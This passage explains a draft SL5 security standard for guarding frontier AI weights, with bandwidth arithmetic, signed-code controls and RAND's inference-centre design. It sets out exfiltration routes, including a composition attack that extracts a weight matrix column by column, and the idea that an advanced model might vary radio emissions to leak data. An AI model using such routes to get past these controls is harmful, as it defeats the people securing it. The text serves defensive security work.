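The standard is voluntary and still a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026). It covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft is written as additions to SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, which NIST publishes. NIST's July workshop on AI data centres included a talk on the standard (NIST, 2026), but the standard isn't a NIST document.

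### What may run inside a Weight Enclave

A company that follows the standard does its most sensitive work on an *SL5 Network*, which has no connection to any outside network. This network contains one or more *Weight Enclaves*. A Weight Enclave is a group of machines in a single building, not a protected region of one processor's memory like the enclaves in the Gemini test. It holds the weights of *covered models* and every system that reads those weights directly. Covered models are the ones the company has decided need SL5 protection. Training, fine-tuning and inference on these models all happen in a Weight Enclave, as does *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour.

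The main rule about code is control CM-7(5), "Least Functionality | Authorized Software - Allow-by-exception". Nothing may run in a Weight Enclave unless the company has tested and cryptographically signed it. The standard also prohibits interactive coding environments there, so a researcher can't type commands at a machine that holds the weights.

Five other controls set most of the remaining limits:

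| Control | Requirement | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration" | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave | What the limit should be |
| SC-7(21) | Each enclave is in one building and has no direct network link to another enclave | How to train one model across several sites |
| SC-32, "System Partitioning" | Enclaves are physically and logically separate from the rest of the network | Whether that means separate racks, rooms or buildings |
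| SC-49, "Hardware-Enforced Separation and Policy Enforcement" | The AI chip itself blocks its host computer from reading sensitive memory | Whether chips that meet the hardware requirements will be available in time |
| SI-7(15), "Code Authentication" | The chip runs only signed code, and a hostile host can't misuse that code to extract secrets | Whether the proposed ways of preventing misuse are practical |

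The draft is vague about how to test software. CM-7(5) refers to control SA-11, "Developer Testing and Evaluation", but the task force's added guidance there is about hardware, with steps such as physical inspection and counterfeit detection. NIST's general text for SA-11 mentions code review and automated analysis. Neither gives a test that a training script would have to pass, and the earlier results on checking programs suggest that such a test will be hard to write.

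Other systems on the SL5 Network can send requests and signed code to an enclave. Version 0.1 doesn't list which requests an enclave should accept. An interface with a few fixed operations, such as Tinker's, would fit these rules well.

Code that a covered model writes runs outside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main users of SL5 to be companies close to automating AI research, where models will design and run experiments. The model runs inside the enclave and sends its experiments to confined machines elsewhere on the SL5 Network, where the code doesn't need full human review. Amazon's Sandman separates weights from commands in the same way. An experiment on the covered weights themselves can't run on those machines, so its code must be tested and signed, like everything else that runs in the enclave.

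### How a slow link protects a large file

SC-7(10) relies on the size of the weights. If a file has S bytes and the link out of the enclave carries at most B bytes a second, copying the file takes at least

T = S / B

One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, it takes 800 seconds to copy, or about 13 minutes. At one megabyte a second it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The standard sets no figure, so the limits in this table are only examples:

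| Outbound limit | 1 terabyte of weights | The billing researcher's 16-gigabyte model | 2 kilobytes of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 13 seconds | 1.6 microseconds |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 4.4 hours | 2 milliseconds |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 18.5 days | 0.2 seconds |

Hardware must enforce the limit so that an attacker who controls every program in the enclave can't raise it. Unlike monitoring, which the standard also requires, the limit works even if nobody notices the theft.

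The company has to leave enough capacity for its own work. Suppose 1,000 copies of a covered model each write 50 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, for a total of 200 kilobytes a second. If the company sets the limit at that rate and a thief could use all of it, stealing a terabyte would take 58 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output before it leaves, for example by removing the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. If reasoning makes up 90% of the tokens, the limit can drop to 20 kilobytes a second, and the same theft would take about 19 months.

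An attacker who plans to spend years might accept 19 months. They could also shrink the weights first. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the time to under five months. So the limit gives the monitoring time to work, and it gives much more time for large models than for small ones. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes models much larger than the output that must leave, and that other controls are necessary where this isn't true.

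Anything too large for the link has to travel on encrypted disks. The link's speed limit doesn't apply to disks carried out of the building, so securing this route depends on staff and locked doors. Under AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", two people must approve sensitive operations, and for operations on weights, one of them must have the highest of the standard's five staff clearances.

Attackers may also get data out without using the link. Electronic equipment gives off radio waves, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced model might be able to vary these to send messages. They require shielded racks that weaken such signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues for tolerating slow leaks, since an imperfect air gap can be vastly cheaper. That paper is about how inspectors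 could verify what a foreign data centre is doing, but its reasoning is similar to that behind the bandwidth limit.

### Secrets that fit through a slow link

At one megabyte a second, a 39-byte password crosses the boundary in 39 microseconds, and any bandwidth limit loose enough to allow useful answers would also let the password through.

Thiergart said in her talk that an algorithmic secret, such as a better way to train a model, can be a couple of lines of code, which makes it much harder to protect than weights. Researchers also carry such secrets in their heads. An algorithmic secret may help a rival more than weights would, because it applies to the next model as well as the current one.

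The standard counts research and software among the things to protect, but relies on other measures for them. A secret that leaves a Weight Enclave is still on the SL5 Network, which has no outside connection. Protection then depends on vetting staff, restricting access to buildings and watching for insider threats. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, concludes that protecting insights against the most capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and that some measures might need government help. It leaves each organisation to decide which insights justify such measures.

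A model's answers are another gap. One megabyte of text a second is about 86 gigabytes a day, or more than 20 billion tokens at four bytes each. Someone who collected that much could use it to train an imitation of the model without taking any weights, as a Tinker user could, but they would still have to get the text off the SL5 Network.

### Approved operations in a harmful order

Even if every program is signed, running them in combination may be unsafe. A host computer normally controls which operations an AI chip runs and in what order. An attacker who controls the host can't add their own operations, because the chip rejects unsigned code, but they may be able to arrange signed operations in a way that leaks secrets. Thiergart and colleagues call this a *composition attack*.

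Suppose the chip has two approved operations. One multiplies a weight matrix W by a list of numbers, as every layer of a language model does. The other sends a result out as an answer. The attacker supplies a list with a 1 in the first place and 0 everywhere else. The product is the first column of W, and the attacker sends it to their own account as if it were an answer. If W has 4,096 columns, 4,096 such requests, each with the 1 in a different place, reveal the whole matrix.

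SI-7(15) requires companies to prevent this. It gives two examples of how they might.

*Task sequence attestation* enforces the order in which a workload's operations run. The company approves a complete sequence, such as all the layers of the model from the prompt to the next token, and the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) checks that operations follow it. In the example, the firmware would block a result from being sent out after the first layer, because the approved sequence continues with the second. Unlike ordinary attestation, this also covers what the software does after it loads. Thiergart and colleagues cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that works this way without trusting the host's processor.

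A *fused kernel* combines the work of many GPU programs into one, so the host can only start it and collect the final result. If a single kernel did all the computation from the prompt to the next token, each run would output one of perhaps 100,000 tokens, or about 17 bits of information. The company would still have to verify that the kernel leaks nothing, either in one run or over many. This approach doesn't need the chip maker's cooperation, but it makes the software harder to write, especially for a model that spans many chips.

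In an appendix, Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such mechanisms are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. They don't explain their doubts, but it's fairly easy to see where the problems would be:

- Inference repeats nearly the same calculation for every token, so it is the best fit. Even so, prompts differ in length, and efficient services keep regrouping the requests they process together.
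- Training adds the calculation of gradients, the updates to the weights, communication between chips, and checkpoints. Researchers change these parts often, and each change would need a new approved sequence or a newly verified kernel.
- Fine-tuning is manageable if the method stays fixed and only the data changes. A new loss function or optimiser brings back the problems of training.
- Interpretability researchers want to see activations, which these mechanisms are supposed to keep inside. They often don't know which ones they need until they have looked at others. An approved sequence would have to include a step that sends internal values out, and a thief wants the same step.

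The hardware is another obstacle. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected environment in the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and the makers of commercial chips don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks. New security features take years to design, so companies have to agree on them with chip makers long before buying the chips.

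### RAND's inference centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) avoids many of these problems by excluding model development. It proposes purpose-built facilities that only run trained models and protect them at SL5. The software is fixed. Designers start from what the centre has to do and work down to the circuits, including only the features needed for that.

RAND's centre is divided into strictly separate parts, and *data diodes* carry information between them. A data diode is a link that physically carries data in one direction only, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no software change can reverse it. A centre that answers questions needs a way in and a way out, but with diodes these can be separate routes, so the part that receives questions cannot send anything back along the same line.

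Diodes are inconvenient because the sender never gets confirmation that its data arrived. They also control only the direction in which data moves, so an answer that leaves by the proper route can still contain a secret. The programs that handle answers therefore have to be reliable.

RAND recommends *formal methods* for the most important components, including the protocols that connect the separate parts. Engineers write down precisely what a component should do, then prove mathematically that it always does it. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because each proof concerns one small program built for the purpose. The proof covers only what the engineers wrote down, so if their description leaves out the timing of messages, for instance, a timing side channel could remain.

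RAND concedes that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make the centres unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also says that operators could build them today with proven technologies. This seems plausible for the components, since diodes and verified software already exist. But RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so nobody has yet shown that the whole centre works.

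Comer and Young (2026) argue for the same kind of restriction in a March talk, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They began with a generic AI data centre and repeatedly removed steps and features it didn't need, until they had fixed software, no networking, few people on site, and a service that may be slow or intermittent. They concluded that the alternative, adding security controls to a general-purpose system, has "limited upside". That is close to a criticism of the SL5 standard, which adds controls to a network where people still do research. Their slides give no measurements to support this conclusion, but OpenAI's experience with its package mirror and DNS filter also suggests it.

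### Why a finished model is easier to confine

Serving a model and developing one both require access to its weights, but they differ in almost everything else an operator would want to restrict.

The program that serves a model can stay the same for months, and a company can spend a great deal on reviewing it because the result applies to every request. A program under development changes daily, so a review of one day's version gives little assurance about the next.

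A fixed model's weights also stay the same, so the operator can store them read-only and compare them with a known fingerprint whenever the machines start. During training the weights change at every step, so the operator has no fingerprint known in advance to check them against, which makes sabotage much harder to detect.

Inference and training differ most in how much data they produce. A model with 500 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up one terabyte. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 kilobytes, or one 250-millionth as much, so a slow link hardly hinders inference. Training produces checkpoints, which contain the weights and, with the usual optimiser, AdamW, two running averages for each parameter. If each average takes four bytes, a full checkpoint is 5 terabytes and would take 58 days to leave the enclave at one megabyte a second. Checkpoints therefore have to stay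 inside the enclave or travel on disks.

Training across several enclaves is even harder, because the sites would have to combine their gradients, which at two bytes per parameter come to another terabyte each time. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative possibility, reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange gradients once a day by disk. They accept that training across sites may be infeasible under their rules.

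A system that serves a model may receive prompts from many strangers, and its flaws remain if its software never changes. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. The two designs partly answer this. Under the standard, a company can run its models for its own staff but not for customers, because the SL5 Network has no outside connection. RAND's centre could serve other people, but only a few and with limited connections, so neither design would suit a public chatbot.

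### The cost in research speed

The strongest objection to the standard is that it would slow research so much that no company would adopt it unless its competitors did too. OpenAI has already complained of a competitive disadvantage after an 11-day pause, and SL5's restrictions would be permanent.

The rule against interactive coding could be the most burdensome part. Suppose an interpretability researcher changes a few lines of her script 20 times in a day, looking at the model's activations after each change. If testing and signing each version takes half an hour, she waits ten hours. In practice she would try fewer ideas, or plan longer experiments and hope that nothing surprising came up.

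People may access the SL5 Network only from *Red Zones*, rooms without windows, phones or other wireless devices. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter them unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Read literally, this means that a researcher without that clearance would need to be escorted all day by someone who has it, even if she never used the weights. Thiergart and colleagues may not have intended this, since elsewhere they describe the clearance as one for people who look after the weights. Outside data must also be held in a separate area until it passes screening for malicious content, and they admit that no reliable screening method exists yet.

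They answer the objection mainly by separating the enclave from the wider network. Most code never needs covered weights, so researchers and models can write and run it on the SL5 Network without the full review. A covered model can send out a plan for an experiment, and less capable models can carry it out on that network. Staff can also work from an office in a city such as San Francisco, connected to the data centre by encrypted links. This partly meets Adler's objection that disconnected data centres would force researchers to move to them. However, Thiergart and colleagues aren't certain that anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link.

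They also don't propose that companies accept these costs now. The task force wants SL5 to be available for when AI systems do much of the research themselves and stolen weights would be worth far more. Thiergart has rejected stricter arrangements, saying that dividing information among staff, as government programmes do, would bring "prohibitive productivity costs".

This works well for research that doesn't involve the most capable model, which Redwood Research's estimate suggests could be the majority. It works much less well for training and interpretability, which have to happen inside the enclave. It may also become less effective as research is automated. If the covered model is the company's best researcher, experiments on its own weights may be the most valuable, and they need the slowest approval.

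Nobody has measured the loss in research productivity. The task force is building prototype data centres with leading developers, and *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, MATS's description of research posts with the group, lists measuring researchers' productivity behind an air gap as work still to do. A developer could learn something sooner by having one interpretability team work under the code rules for a month and counting the experiments it finishes.
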